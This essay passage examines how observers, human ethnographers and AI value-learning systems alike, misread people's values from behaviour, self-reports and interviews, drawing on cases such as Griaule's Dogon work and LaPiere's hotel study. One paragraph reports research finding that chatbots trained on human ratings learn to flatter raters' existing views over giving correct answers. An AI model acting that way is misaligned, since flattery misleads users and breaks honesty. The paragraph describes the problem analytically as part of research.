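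Goodenough argued that ethnographers should begin from the choices the people themselves were making. A couple on Truk was deciding which lineage's household to join. Terms such as "patrilocal" came from anthropologists who wanted to compare societies, and these terms classified couples by a question few of the couples had asked.

The builders of a value-learning system face the same choice when they list the features that people's rewards might depend on, as the designers of the onion game did. If the list included "lives with the husband's father" but nothing about land, a system observing Truk might conclude that young men enjoy their fathers' company. It could then predict correctly where most couples would live, but its predictions could be badly wrong when a father moved away.

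### How often do ethnographers disagree?

In *The Rashomon Effect*, the anthropologist Karl Heider (1988) gave four kinds of reason why two ethnographers might disagree. The title comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which several people give incompatible accounts of the same crime.

When two ethnographers disagree about a people, one of them may be wrong, though Heider thought few disputes could be settled that way. They may have studied different parts of the society, such as its men and its women, or come at different times. The season can matter as much as the decade. Most ethnographers of the Navajo worked in summer, but John Ladd went in winter and learned about moral matters that people discussed only then. Heider had a similar experience among the Dani of New Guinea. After some three years of fieldwork, he had described their culture as low-intensity, but he had to reconsider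 when he saw their great pig feast for the first time on his fourth visit.

The fourth kind of reason is that the ethnographers looked at the same thing differently. Heider lists many sources of this difference, including their personalities, values, theories, sex, age, earlier fieldwork and the cultures they grew up in. The British studied the Nuer of Sudan, and the French studied the Dogon of Mali. The British anthropologist Mary Douglas had wondered how the accounts of both peoples would have differed if the French had studied the Nuer and the British had studied the Dogon.

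Heider set three items on this list apart: time in the field, command of the language, and rapport with the people. More of these is generally better, although a long stay doesn't guarantee insight. Raoul Naroll compared many ethnographies and found that those based on longer stays reported witchcraft more often, but length of stay made no significant difference to reports of drunken fighting. That makes sense, since anyone can see a fight, but people talk about witches to somebody they know. The other items, such as the observer's nationality, can't be ranked from worse to better in this way.

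Even so, Heider remarked that "ethnographers rarely disagree with each other's interpretations of a culture". *Falsification And Fieldwork In Recent American Anthropology* (1998) quotes the remark and offers an explanation that doesn't depend on the interpretations being right. For much of the twentieth century, there were few anthropologists and many societies that seemed about to disappear, so restudies were rare because sending two people to the same place looked like a waste. Anthropologists who did know the same society followed what one of them called a "gentlemanly code", which limited how far they could criticise each other in print.

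Suppose anthropologists described 1,000 societies, other ethnographers later studied 50 of them, and 25 of the later accounts contradicted the first. Disputes would then affect only one society in 40, and Heider's remark would be true. But the accounts would conflict for half of the societies that were studied twice.

Nobody knows how often ethnographers who study the same people disagree. Bennett, writing four decades before Heider, took it as a general rule that considerable controversy follows when several ethnologists study the same people intensively. But he was writing about a famous controversy, and restudies that confirm the earlier account don't become famous. The well-known cases almost certainly make disagreement look more common than it is.

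The cases are more useful as evidence of where disagreement arises. Bennett thought the rival Pueblo experts' field data would turn out to be much alike. Goodenough and Fischer agreed well enough about who lived in which house. Redfield never suggested that Lewis had made up the quarrels in Tepoztlán. Ethnographers do sometimes get plain facts wrong, as Mead did about rape in Samoa, but the observers in these three pairs disagreed mostly when they inferred what people's behaviour meant to those people. A system that learns values by observation has to make the same kind of inference, and a more complete record of behaviour would not have prevented these observers' disagreements.

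### Do language models expect people to be too rational?

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, learns from a huge amount of text and picks up many assumptions about people before anyone asks it to interpret a person's behaviour. Researchers can measure some of these assumptions, which no one could do with Redfield's.

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (2025, first posted in 2024), Liu, Geng and colleagues asked five language models to predict people's choices between gambles. They tested the models on 9,831 choices, each already made by at least 15 people, and compared the predictions with the simple rule of always taking the option with the higher average payout. People's real choices correlated 0.48 with the rule, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. When OpenAI's GPT-4o reasoned step by step before answering,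 its predictions correlated 0.94 with the rule but only 0.61 with people's real choices. When the researchers asked it to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers came closer to what people had chosen.

"Rational" is a slightly loaded word for this rule, because somebody who takes a sure $5 over an even chance of $11 is being cautious and may have good reasons. But wrongly assuming that people follow the rule matters a lot when inferring their values. Suppose a farmer can plant either a field that yields 5 baskets of yams every year or one that yields 12 baskets in half of all years and nothing in the rest, for an average of 6. She plants the first because a year with nothing would ruin her. An observer who assumes that she goes by averages has to explain why she gave up a basket a year, and may wrongly conclude that she is attached to the land or dislikes the walk to the other field.

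In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues had the models infer preferences from choices. The models ranked 47 choices, such as taking a single sweet and leaving a pair of others, by how strongly each suggested a liking for the chosen sweet. GPT-4o's ranking correlated 0.97 with people's ranking in an earlier study, and about 0.95 with the ranking that follows from assuming a nearly rational chooser. For choices between electric shocks, where people themselves follow the rational model less closely, the correlation with people was 0.87.

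People evidently interpret each other in much the same way, so a person who checks the model's inferences will tend to find them convincing. This makes agreement between a human and a machine a poor test of whether the inferences are right. The sweets experiment doesn't show that either the people or the model was wrong, since there were no known preferences to compare the rankings with. Liu and colleagues didn't have people predict the gambles, so we can't tell whether a human observer would have done better than GPT-4o. Earlier psychologists had found that people, too, expect others to be closer to neutral about risk than they are themselves.

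Tests on newer models give a more mixed picture. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) reports on models playing a game in which everybody picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to some fraction of the average, often two-thirds. With two-thirds, if the others choose at random, their average will be about 50 and the best guess is about 33. If the others reason the same way, the best guess is about 22, and so on down to 0. People seldom take this reasoning far. In a 1995 experiment, nobody chose 0 and only 6 per cent chose a number below 10. Most of the models picked lower numbers than people had in the same situations, and Alekseenko and colleagues concluded that the models treated their opponents as more sophisticated than human players do.

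That version used models from 2024. According to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*, the published version included Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick and came to the same conclusion. But the models adjusted their play when the researchers described the opponents differently, and Alekseenko and colleagues mention another game in which models reasoned less deeply than people.

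*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent test, covers 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its tasks draw on economic games played by thousands of people and on a large personality survey. General-purpose models predicted the average response more accurately than models trained specially on behavioural data, but they underestimated how much people differ. An accurate average can hide this fault. A model that predicted a gift of 30 per cent from every Ik player in Townsend's games would get the average about right but miss that the most common gift was nothing. Huang and colleagues found that further training on varied behavioural data could improve both the individual predictions and the spread, so the fault may be fixable. They did not measure whether the models predicted overly rational behaviour, so their results neither confirm nor overturn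 Liu and colleagues' finding.

Other researchers have looked at what models choose for themselves. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that models built to reason at length choose the highest expected gain unless told otherwise, and *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) finds that such models choose much as a textbook rational agent would. A model could choose this way and still correctly predict that people would choose differently. It becomes a problem if the model uses its own choice as a first guess about somebody else's, as people often do. Attempts to make models choose more like people can also overshoot. In *Sparks of Rationality*, models in which the researchers had induced mild fear never gambled, whereas frightened people just gamble less.

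When models play the part of human subjects, the results depend on the task. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) had models repeat experiments from business research and found that their decisions were, on average, closer to the optimum than people's. One experiment involved forecasting demand from past sales. The best weight to put on the latest change was 0 in a stable market and 0.94 in an unstable one, while people used 0.59 and 0.89. The models reacted less than people in both markets, so their forecasts were better than people's in the stable market and worse in the unstable one.

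### Whose assumptions does a model bring?

Li An-che argued that Benedict had brought American assumptions to Zuni. The same criticism might apply to most leading models, because the text used to train them is mostly in English and much of it comes from rich Western countries.

Yan Tao and colleagues found some support for this in 2024, when they put questions from international values surveys to several of OpenAI's models. The models' answers resembled those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling a model to answer as someone from a particular country brought its answers closer to that country's actual survey answers in most cases. The models evidently had information about other cultures that they didn't use by default.

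*Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) comes a little nearer to testing a model as an observer, because the models had to reproduce the choices of real people in different places. For two groups of respondents whose everyday language was closer to Chinese, the models did worse in Chinese than in English. If changing the language were enough to give a model the local point of view, they should have done better in Chinese. But the models may just have been less capable in Chinese, so the result doesn't show that they were treating Chinese people as Americans.

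Some researchers doubt that the survey results measure anything stable. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that minor changes in how they presented a question could alter a model's apparent cultural values. A model's position on some cultural dimensions was also a poor guide to its position on others, and instructions to answer from a particular culture's perspective had erratic effects. We would not say that a person who answered this way had a Western outlook, or any outlook. The models may still be projecting, since an observer with unstable opinions can misread other people in a consistent direction. But a map that places a model next to Sweden or Australia is weak evidence about how the model would interpret another people's behavior, such as a gift of yams.

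A survey collects the model's own opinions. To test how it interprets other people, a researcher could give it a record of behaviour, such as a man refusing office, and ask for the reason. People from the man's community, the United States and China would then judge the answer. If the model's interpretations regularly matched the Americans' and not the community's, that would be good evidence of projection. A model that switched from Benedict's interpretation to Li's would have replaced an American assumption with a Chinese one, and its answer might still leave out witchcraft.

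The man couldn't be a Zuni, though. The training text of every large model almost certainly includes *Patterns of Culture* and decades of commentary on it, so a model that called the Zuni modest might only be repeating Benedict's projection. The researcher would need a community that no well-known ethnographer has described.

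## Can people's own accounts correct what the observer sees?

An observer who can't tell whether a man refuses office out of modesty, good manners or fear of witchcraft can ask him. But answering is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to it too, and the observer still has to assume something about how people arrive at their answers. The natural assumption is that they remember what happened, know their own minds and tell the truth. Researchers have tested memory most thoroughly, because they can compare it with a record.

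### What people remember doing

Bernard, Killworth and colleagues reviewed dozens of such comparisons in *The Problem of Informant Accuracy* (1984) and concluded that, on average, about half of what informants report is probably incorrect in some way.

H. Russell Bernard, an anthropologist, and Peter Killworth, a mathematician, had run several of the studies themselves, in groups whose conversations left a record. In one, deaf people in the Washington area who wrote to each other by teletype ranked one another by how often they were in touch. Twenty-five of them then logged the output of their machines for three weeks. The person each had contacted most was in their top four only 52 per cent of the time. Radio amateurs, who are used to keeping logs, were no more accurate than anyone else.

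In *Informant Accuracy in Social Network Data V*, Bernard, Killworth and Sailer tested whether people recall their communication more accurately when it is recent. They used an early computer conferencing system that recorded every private message. The computer asked 57 paid volunteers whom they had written to during periods of different lengths, some just ended and some weeks past. People generally remembered recent periods better, but recency explained only about 6 per cent of the variation in accuracy.

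Thomas Weisner and colleagues asked children who was taking care of them, and compared their answers with trained observers' judgements. The two agreed a little less than half the time. They agreed about 80 per cent of the time on whether the child was caring for somebody else. The children weren't necessarily wrong when they disagreed with the observers. An observer who sees a girl playing beside her older sister may record that the sister is in charge, while the girl names her mother, who is out of sight but will scold them both if anything happens. Weisner's team thought the children were describing a role as they felt it. Someone studying how the family divides responsibility might prefer the girl's answer.

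Other studies in the review checked people's reports against official records:

| Who answered | What they reported | How many were right |
|---|---|---|
| British government employees who had taken no sick leave | Days of leave taken | 192 of 205 |
| British government employees who had taken some | Days of leave taken | 74 of 228 |
| Americans who had voted in 1976 | Whether they had voted | 1,390 of 1,417 |
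| Americans who had neither registered nor voted | Whether they had voted | 519 of 736 |
| People who had signed a petition in Idaho over a year earlier | Whether they had signed | 56 per cent |

The figure of one half is a rough average of very different results, so it is a poor guide to the accuracy of any particular statement. Community leaders in rural Mexico, for example, accurately reported when electricity had arrived, which was public knowledge, but disagreed widely about how many people ate eggs.

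The errors also tend to go in one direction. Of the Americans who had not voted, 29 per cent claimed they had, while only 2 per cent of those who had voted denied it. Although these answers are poor evidence of who voted, they are good evidence that Americans think people ought to vote. Bernard and Killworth noticed something similar in their data, where people gave much the same answers when asked whom they talked to as when asked whom they liked. This might not be a problem for an observer studying values.

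The wording of a question can determine whether people overstate or understate what they do. The linguist Nancy Dorian knew a community of Gaelic speakers in Scotland well enough to judge their answers. They exaggerated how much they used Gaelic with their spouses and children when she asked whom they spoke it with, but understated their use of it when she asked which topics they discussed in it. People she had heard discussing local affairs in Gaelic said they never did.

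All these studies compare a report with an event. Bernard and colleagues point out that researchers can't do this when somebody says that abortion is wrong or that the ancestors are slow to anger, because there is no outside fact to check the answer against. Such answers still aren't necessarily reliable. Bilmes (1975) argues in *Misinformation in verbal accounts* that people's reports of their own inner states pass through filters too.

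### Remembering what usually happens

To explain the direction of the errors, the anthropologists Roy D'Andrade and Richard Shweder argued that people store events in memory under labels their culture supplies, and later reconstruct the events from what the culture says goes together. When Shweder and D'Andrade told people that someone had self-esteem, most judged that the person was probably a leader. Yet Shweder had also found that people believe most of those with self-esteem are not leaders. People associate the two ideas and mistake the association for a fact about how often the traits occur together. An ethnographer who relies on memories to work out which customs or traits go together may therefore describe how informants think they go together.

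David Kronenfeld, who also co-wrote the review, questioned people as they left restaurants. They agreed with each other more about what the waiters wore than about what the waitresses wore, although none of the restaurants had waiters. They also described the music in more detail when there hadn't been any. With nothing to remember, they seem to have accepted what the question implied and described a typical restaurant.

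The anthropologist A. Kimball Romney thought the review was too pessimistic. In *Predicting the Structure of a Communications Network from Recalled Data*, Romney and Faust (1982) reanalysed one of Bernard and Killworth's data sets and found that people's recollections corresponded closely to the observed behaviour. They examined the structure of the whole group, whereas Bernard and Killworth had mostly checked whether each person could name their own contacts. The results are compatible, and the computer experiment had also found that people collectively knew some broad facts about who communicated with whom.

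In *Predicting informant accuracy from patterns of recall among individuals* (1984), Romney and Susan Weller showed that they could identify the more accurate informants from the pattern of everyone's answers, without looking at the behaviour. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) developed this idea into the cultural consensus model, which uses agreement among informants to estimate how well each knows their culture.

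In 1987 the sociologist Linton Freeman, with Romney and Sue Freeman, tested memory in a series of university seminars. They asked people to recall who had attended a particular session. People tended to forget occasional visitors and to mistakenly remember regulars who had been absent. Their answers were a better guide to who usually came than to who came that day. According to Neal (2016), this work led to the view that people struggle to report specific interactions but may be more accurate about stable, long-term patterns.

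This is encouraging for value learning, since what a person usually does is normally better evidence of their values than what they did on a particular day. But the exceptions can matter most. Suppose the woman with the yams gives a basket away on nine harvest days out of ten, and her cousin says that she gives one away every day. The cousin is wrong only about the day the woman kept her basket. If she had quarrelled with her neighbour the day before, her keeping it might have been the observer's only evidence that she gives out of fondness.

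It also matters whether people fall back on what usually happened, as they did in Linton Freeman's seminars, or on what ought to happen, like the non-voters who claimed to have voted. An observer needs to care about the difference only where conduct departs from custom, as it did for girls in Samoa. In such cases, informants may agree with one another because they all know the rule. Bernard and colleagues warned that agreement can come from a shared norm as easily as from shared experience.

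Kronenfeld and a colleague tried to separate what people remembered from what they assumed by challenging their answers. They questioned an audience that had just left a room with a blue chalkboard. Most said the board was green, as every other board on campus was, and a few said it was blue. When the experimenter suggested they were mistaken, those who had said blue kept their answer, while most of those who had said green quickly changed theirs. The test is ingenious, but it only works with people willing to contradict the person asking.

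### Griaule among the Dogon

The French anthropologist Marcel Griaule studied the Dogon of Mali from 1931 until his death in 1956. His early publications describe masks, funerals and other customs. In 1948 he published *Dieu d'eau*, an account of his conversations with a blind elder called Ogotemmêli, who told him a creation myth that explained everything from weaving to the design of houses. *Le renard pâle*, which his collaborator Germaine Dieterlen completed after his death, contains a very different creation myth. It also says the Dogon knew that the star Sirius has a small, dense companion. The companion is invisible without a telescope, so some writers concluded that visitors from space had told the Dogon about it.

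The Dutch anthropologist Walter van Beek began fieldwork in 1979 in Tireli, a village of about 1,800 people a few miles from Griaule's base at Sanga, and kept returning for a decade. In *Dogon Restudied*, van Beek (1991) reports that the villagers recognised neither creation myth. They knew Sirius as the hunter's star, but even Griaule's surviving informants had never understood it to be a double star. However, much of what Griaule and his team had written before 1948 was still recognisable, which makes it harder to argue that the myths had disappeared because Dogon culture had changed.

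Van Beek thought that Griaule and a few clever informants had created the myths together, mostly without realising it. He did not accuse anyone of fraud. Griaule was a forceful white man in a French colony. He paid his informants, worked through interpreters and made his interests clear. The Dogon consider it rude to contradict a superior. They also enjoy verbal performance, and one of their masked dances made fun of an anthropologist with a notebook asking silly questions.

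Griaule's research on insects shows how this could work. He collected specimens and expected the Dogon to have a separate name for each. The Dogon distinguish two kinds of dung beetle, red and black, but Griaule obtained names for 24, including one for a beetle found in the dung of grey horses. Van Beek recalls in *Haunting Griaule* (2004) that when he read some of these names to people in Tireli, they burst out laughing.

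Van Beek had started a similar game by accident. While looking for the basic colour words in Dogon, he showed two men a chart of 440 colours, and they competed to find the funniest name for each one. He knew enough of the language to get the jokes. If he had taken the names seriously and recorded them through an interpreter, he says, he could have published an article much like Griaule's.

Some of Griaule's questions contained part of the answer. He asked Ogotemmêli who came to drink the blood of a sacrifice, which presupposes that somebody does, much as Kronenfeld's question presupposed waiters. Anne Doquet, who later studied Griaule's field notes, found a jumble of symbols and fragments of myth where the book has an orderly series of revelations.

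Van Beek's explanation of the Sirius story is more speculative. Griaule had studied astronomy in Paris, and van Beek suspects that Griaule heard about neighbouring stars of different "generations" and took them for a star with companions. The evidence for what the informant originally said is another man's memory some thirty years later. Bernard's review gives reason to distrust that kind of testimony.

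Griaule's defenders had several replies. His daughter, the linguist Geneviève Calame-Griaule, argued that van Beek had not followed the proper steps for acquiring Dogon knowledge, and that villagers may have taken him for an agent sent by the authorities to test whether they were good Muslims. Dieterlen had attributed the differences between the two myths to successive levels of initiation. Rogier Bedaux, an archaeologist who worked in the region, commented that failing to find a belief fifty years later doesn't prove that nobody held it, and asked for detailed life histories of van Beek's informants.

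Mary Douglas doubted that van Beek could refute Griaule's fieldwork, though she didn't defend it. She thought *Dieu d'eau* was obviously one brilliant man's thinking, and that reading parts of it to other Dogon was an odd way to test it. She also pointed out that many African societies have specialists who guard their knowledge, and wanted to know whom van Beek had asked.

Secrecy is the hardest of these objections to answer, because people keeping a secret and people who have never heard it will both deny knowing it. But Griaule estimated that about 15 per cent of Dogon had the deeper knowledge. In a village the size of Tireli, that would be some 270 people, and it is hard to believe they all hid it from van Beek for ten years. If only Ogotemmêli and a handful of others knew the myths, the books may accurately describe those men's beliefs, but not those of the Dogon as a whole.

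Van Beek's informants had their own reasons to say no when he asked about Griaule's findings. People in Tireli already resented the tall tales that guides from Sanga told tourists, and van Beek admits that he arrived sceptical. To guard against these biases, he formed his own picture of Dogon religion before he mentioned Griaule's, and told people that "I don't know" was an excellent answer. Stronger support comes from independent evidence by Jacky Bouju, who had worked among other Dogon for ten years and confirmed 17 of the 19 differences that van Beek listed between Griaule's findings and van Beek's own.

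Beliefs that begin in an interview can spread. One of Griaule's interpreters came to regard Ogotemmêli's teachings as sacred truth. In Tireli, an elder told van Beek that a mask was "the mask of the hand", which sounded like Griaule's theory that it represented the hand of God. The elder had picked up the phrase from a tour guide and didn't know what it meant. A less careful visitor could have recorded his remark as independent confirmation of the theory.

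### The Chinese couple and the hotels

Even people who answer honestly and without prompting may not act as they say they would. Between 1930 and 1932 the American sociologist Richard LaPiere drove about 10,000 miles around the United States with a young Chinese couple. All 184 restaurants they visited served them, and only one of the 67 hotels and other lodgings they tried turned them away. Six months after visiting each place, LaPiere wrote to ask whether it would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that replied, more than 90 per cent said no.

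LaPiere published the results in 1934, and social scientists have cited them ever since as evidence that attitudes don't predict behaviour. The design is too weak to show that:

- Only about half the businesses replied, and the person who answered the letter may not have been the one who had served the couple.
- The letter asked about Chinese people in general, whereas the staff had met two well-dressed, smiling people who spoke good English and were travelling with a white man.
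- LaPiere asked what the business would do, not what anyone felt about Chinese people, so strictly speaking he compared a prediction with an action.

He wrote to similar businesses that he had not visited, to check whether his visits had turned owners against Chinese guests. Their answers were much the same, so the visits probably hadn't.

The result is still striking, but the letters may have reflected real prejudice. A prejudiced clerk could have admitted a polite couple to avoid an embarrassing scene at the desk, yet found it easier to write "no" on a form. American law at the time barred Chinese immigrants from becoming citizens. An observer in the back seat who concluded that Americans had nothing against Chinese people would have been badly wrong, and the letters would have helped correct that mistake.

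Later researchers found that attitudes predict behaviour better when the two are equally general. Russell Weigel and Lee Newman asked people about the environment and then gave them several chances to act on their views, such as by signing petitions or recycling. People's attitudes had a correlation of 0.62 with an index of all their actions, considerably higher than with single actions. Linton Freeman and his colleagues similarly found, in studying memory, that people's statements describe their habits better than they describe any one occasion. Bernard and colleagues were unimpressed by Weigel and Newman's result, because that correlation still leaves about 62 per cent of the variation in behaviour unexplained.

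### Watching or interviewing

In 2014 the sociologists Colin Jerolmack and Shamus Khan revived LaPiere's complaint in "Talk Is Cheap". They accused many of their colleagues of an "attitudinal fallacy", inferring what people do from what they say in interviews and surveys. They argued that people act in particular situations, with others present, and that an interview is a different situation with its own demands, whereas ethnographers can watch the situations they want to explain. In an earlier book about an elite American boarding school, Khan reported that students credited their success to hard work, though he saw few of them working very hard. Jerolmack and Khan accepted that interviews are useful for studying how people account for themselves.

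Stephen Vaisey, another sociologist, replied that the attitudinal fallacy was a fallacy, because researchers can test whether people's words predict their actions and often find that they do. In 2009 he had published a study of American teenagers who struggled to explain their moral views in interviews. When they chose from a short list of ways to decide what was right, such as doing what would make them happy or doing what God or scripture says, their choices helped to predict behaviour like drinking and cheating more than two years later.

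Vaisey's result suggests that people can recognise a value they can't put into words, so asking them may still reveal it. But the teenagers also reported their own behaviour. A teenager who wanted to appear devout might choose the religious answer and under-report drinking, so at least part of the link between the two could come from how people answer surveys.

Michèle Lamont and Ann Swidler, who had both written books based on interviews, objected that Jerolmack and Khan treated the interview as a poor substitute for being there. Interviews can reveal what people hope for, how they imagine a good life and whom they look down on, which may never come up while an ethnographer is watching. Lamont had asked professional men in France and the United States what kinds of people they felt superior or inferior to. The French put more weight on culture and refinement, and the Americans on money and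 success. Interviewing also let her compare men in several cities, which would take one ethnographer many years. Lamont and Swidler wanted researchers to choose the method that suits the question rather than defend one as the best.

Jerolmack and Khan have the better case on predicting conduct, especially when people can easily tell which answer is approved. But people use values, in Kluckhohn's sense, to justify themselves and criticise others, and they do much of that in words. Khan's students may really have admired hard work, or they may have been repeating a norm, and neither interviewing them nor watching them relax would settle which.

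The most useful talk may be what people say to one another. Van Beek once asked a Dogon elder about a bent piece of iron on a ritual staff, and the elder began to explain that it might represent a bird. His son-in-law politely asked whether this was really *tem*, their word for customary knowledge, and the interpretation turned out to be the old man's own idea. Van Beek's questions alone probably wouldn't have drawn out that correction. Gossip, excuses and accusations can also reveal things an observer's questions would miss, and an ethnographer who lives in a village will hear plenty of them.

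### Training AI on words and choices

AI developers already use both kinds of evidence. Social media companies train their ranking systems largely on what users click, share and reply to. In 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's ranking with what its users said they wanted. The ranking showed people more political posts expressing anger and hostility than a chronological feed did, and users said they did not prefer the political posts it selected. When the researchers ranked posts by users' stated preferences instead, hostile content fell, but people may have seen more posts that matched their views.

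When someone clicks on an insult and regrets it, it is reasonable to treat the click as a weakness and believe what they say they want. But people also claim to want serious news because it is respectable, much as non-voters claim to have voted. An observer can't tell which explanation is correct from clicks and survey answers alone. Actions that take more effort can help. If a user installs a program to block the feed, that is evidence that they meant what they said, but a system that counts only clicks will miss it.

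A hired rater's pick between two chatbot answers has some of the weaknesses of LaPiere's letter, even though it looks like a choice, because the rater usually doesn't have to live with the answer. Raters can also reward answers they wouldn't defend. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that flattered their existing views to a correct one. A chatbot trained on such ratings learns what pleases the rater, much as Griaule's informants learned what pleased him.

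In 2020 Hong Jun Jeon, Milli and Anca Dragan proposed a way to combine different kinds of evidence. Their method treats each demonstration, correction or comparison as a roughly rational choice from a set of options, and looks for one reward function that explains them all. A spoken answer can fit the same scheme, as a choice among the things the person could have said. But people choose their words partly to be polite or to look good. A system that ignores this will have the wrong model of how people decide what to say, and more interviews won't correct that model.

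A system can learn from even a doubtful answer if it models the pressure to give the proper one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the women who give away yams do so from conviction and half from fear of gossip. The system asks one of them whether she would still give if nobody ever found out. Suppose 95 per cent of the convinced women say yes, and so do 70 per cent of the fearful ones, because it is the proper thing to say. A yes then raises the probability that she gives from conviction only from 50 to 58 per cent, but a no lowers it to 14 per cent. An admission that goes against the norm is therefore far more informative than an answer that follows it. But the system can use her answer this way only if it already knows which answer her village considers proper.

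## Do people behave differently when they know they are being studied?

People who know they are being studied can change what they do as well as what they say. A woman who knows that a visitor is writing everything down may give away a basket of yams she would otherwise have kept. This effect, called reactivity, would mislead even an observer who saw and remembered everything.

### Getting used to the visitor

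Ethnographers' main defence against people changing their behaviour for an observer is to stay for a long time. People find it hard to act generous every day for a year, especially in front of neighbours who know how they usually behave, and eventually a quarrel or a bad harvest gives them more pressing concerns than the observer. The argument is plausible, but Bernard, Killworth and their colleagues pointed out in 1984 that nobody knew whether long stays made people react less to being studied. To test this, a researcher would need to know how people behaved before the study began.

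In a 2006 study, Kenneth Leonard and Melkiory Masatu compared the care doctors gave before and during observation at clinics in the Arusha region of Tanzania. Their team watched the doctors work and interviewed patients who had seen them before and after the observers arrived. According to the patients, the quality of care was steady beforehand, jumped by 13 percentage points when the observers came in, and then declined, returning to about its original level between the tenth and fifteenth patient. Patients' forgetfulness can't easily explain a jump at the moment the team arrived.

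People don't always get used to an observer so quickly. In a 2014 study of a Canadian hospital, Jocelyn Srigley and colleagues used electronic counters to record each use of the soap and sanitiser dispensers. Staff used the dispensers about three times as often when a hygiene auditor was in sight. Auditors report on the staff, who therefore have a lasting reason to behave well in front of them, while the Tanzanian doctors may have realised that little would come of the visit. Neither study resembles a year in a village, but they suggest that an observer's novelty fades more readily than people's stake in what the observer thinks.

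A long stay can even give people more reason to hide their behavior from an observer. Freeman's seat on the chiefs' council in Sa'anapu gave him access that few visitors had, but a girl with a secret lover had more to fear from a council member than from a visiting schoolteacher.

### Training a machine to be fair

Developers who train AI systems on human behaviour often assume that the training doesn't change that behaviour. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) tested this assumption in five experiments, reported in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an article from their university, WashU. Participants played the responder in the ultimatum game, the player who accepts or rejects the offer.

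An earlier paper, *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), describes two such experiments in detail. In one, 213 people each accepted or rejected 24 proposals for dividing $10, half from an AI and half from other people. The offers ran from $1 to $6, and the researchers counted $3 or less as unfair. They told about half the players that their choices would train an AI that they would meet in a later session, and showed them a picture of a webcam in every round as a reminder. These players rejected more of the unfair offers than the control group, but no more of the fair ones. Judging by the published test statistics, the gap on unfair offers was about 0.36 standard deviations.

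The other experiment, with 335 people, added a group who learned that only other participants would face the AI. They had nothing to gain from training it, yet they rejected about as many unfair offers as the people who expected to face it. Both groups differed from the control group by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. However, rejecting an offer cost players little money. The researchers paid out only 5 per cent of the winnings from one randomly chosen round, so turning down $3 cost a player at most 15 cents.

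In the 2024 study, people who had trained the AI came back to play again, and the researchers told them that their choices would no longer train anything. They still rejected unfair offers more often. Treiman and colleagues concluded that the new behaviour had become a habit, but some players may have wanted to be consistent with their earlier choices. Either way, a developer can't recover people's ordinary behaviour just by announcing that the training is over.

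It is less clear that the players were trying to make the AI fair. TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, describes a version in which players learned that nobody in the study would meet the AI they trained, and the results were much the same. Kool has suggested that the experiment may just have brought out people's natural tendency to refuse a bad offer. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), players had a selfish reason to accept low offers. The AI would learn how to respond to proposals, and in some versions the players would later make those proposals. Accepting every low offer would have earned them money and trained an opponent they could exploit later. Players rejected unfair offers anyway, which looks more like intuition than strategy.

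The webcam picture is another possible cause, because it may have made people feel watched. But a notice about training doesn't always have an effect. In *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), most participants agreed to let their choices train an AI and didn't read how the training worked. They played like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read the information rejected more unfair offers. The readers chose to read it, so they may have been more scrupulous to begin with. In a second experiment, a detailed notice changed behaviour no more than a brief one.

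### Making a good impression on a machine

Like the hygiene auditor, an AI system that assesses people can change how they behave. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants. People who expected an AI to judge them described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive than people who expected a human judge, mostly because they thought an AI would value that.

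In one study, a group described how they approached tasks without being told about any assessment. They averaged 5.42 on a scale where 7 is the most analytical. People facing a human assessor averaged 5.60, and people facing an AI averaged 5.85, so the shift from the first group was more than twice as large with the AI. Goergen and colleagues treat the first group's average as an approximation of how analytical people really are, though this group was still describing itself to researchers.

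The same people answered again at least four days later, some of them with a different assessor. If an employer had required a score above 6, 27 per cent of participants would have qualified under the AI but not under the human. Some of them would probably have crossed that cutoff even with the same assessor, since people's answers vary from day to day.

In another study, nearly 1,800 people competed for a place in a real pool of research participants by ranking eight of their own attributes, four analytical and four intuitive. They ranked the analytical ones higher when they expected an algorithm to judge them. The difference was small, but here people had something to gain from the impression they made. Melancon (2026), in *Companies are screening job candidates with AI. Does it work?*, describes a separate study that found AI-led job interviews also change how candidates act, and that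 the AI can't detect when they exaggerate.

Goergen and colleagues also found, in an exploratory analysis, that applicants who thought an AI was judging them claimed less concern for ethical and social considerations than those who thought a human was. The bargainers shifted the other way, becoming fairer when they thought they were training an AI. A developer trying to infer people's values therefore can't apply one standard correction to everything people do in front of an AI.

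People's beliefs about the machine seem to matter most. When Goergen and colleagues asked people to write down why their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong, the extra emphasis on analysis disappeared. When the researchers asked for reasons why an algorithm might care about emotion and intuition, people presented themselves as more intuitive than those assessed by a human. Anyone using an AI system to study a village would have to know what the villagers think it is for, and their opinion could change after a news story about AI.

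### When the performance is better evidence

Suppose a father knows that a kitchen robot is learning to cook by watching him. He washes his hands before touching the food, which he often forgets to do when he is alone. If the robot is going to make dinner, what he does while watched is better evidence than his habits, because it shows what he thinks a cook should do. But it will mislead the robot if the robot has to decide whether the salad he made last night is safe for a sick child, because that decision requires knowing his habits.

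Values in Kluckhohn's sense concern what people think it is right to want, so people's behavior while teaching may reflect their values better than their everyday behavior does. Russell's assistance games rely on this kind of teaching. A player who turns down $3 in order to train an AI may show what she thinks is fair better than one who takes the money.

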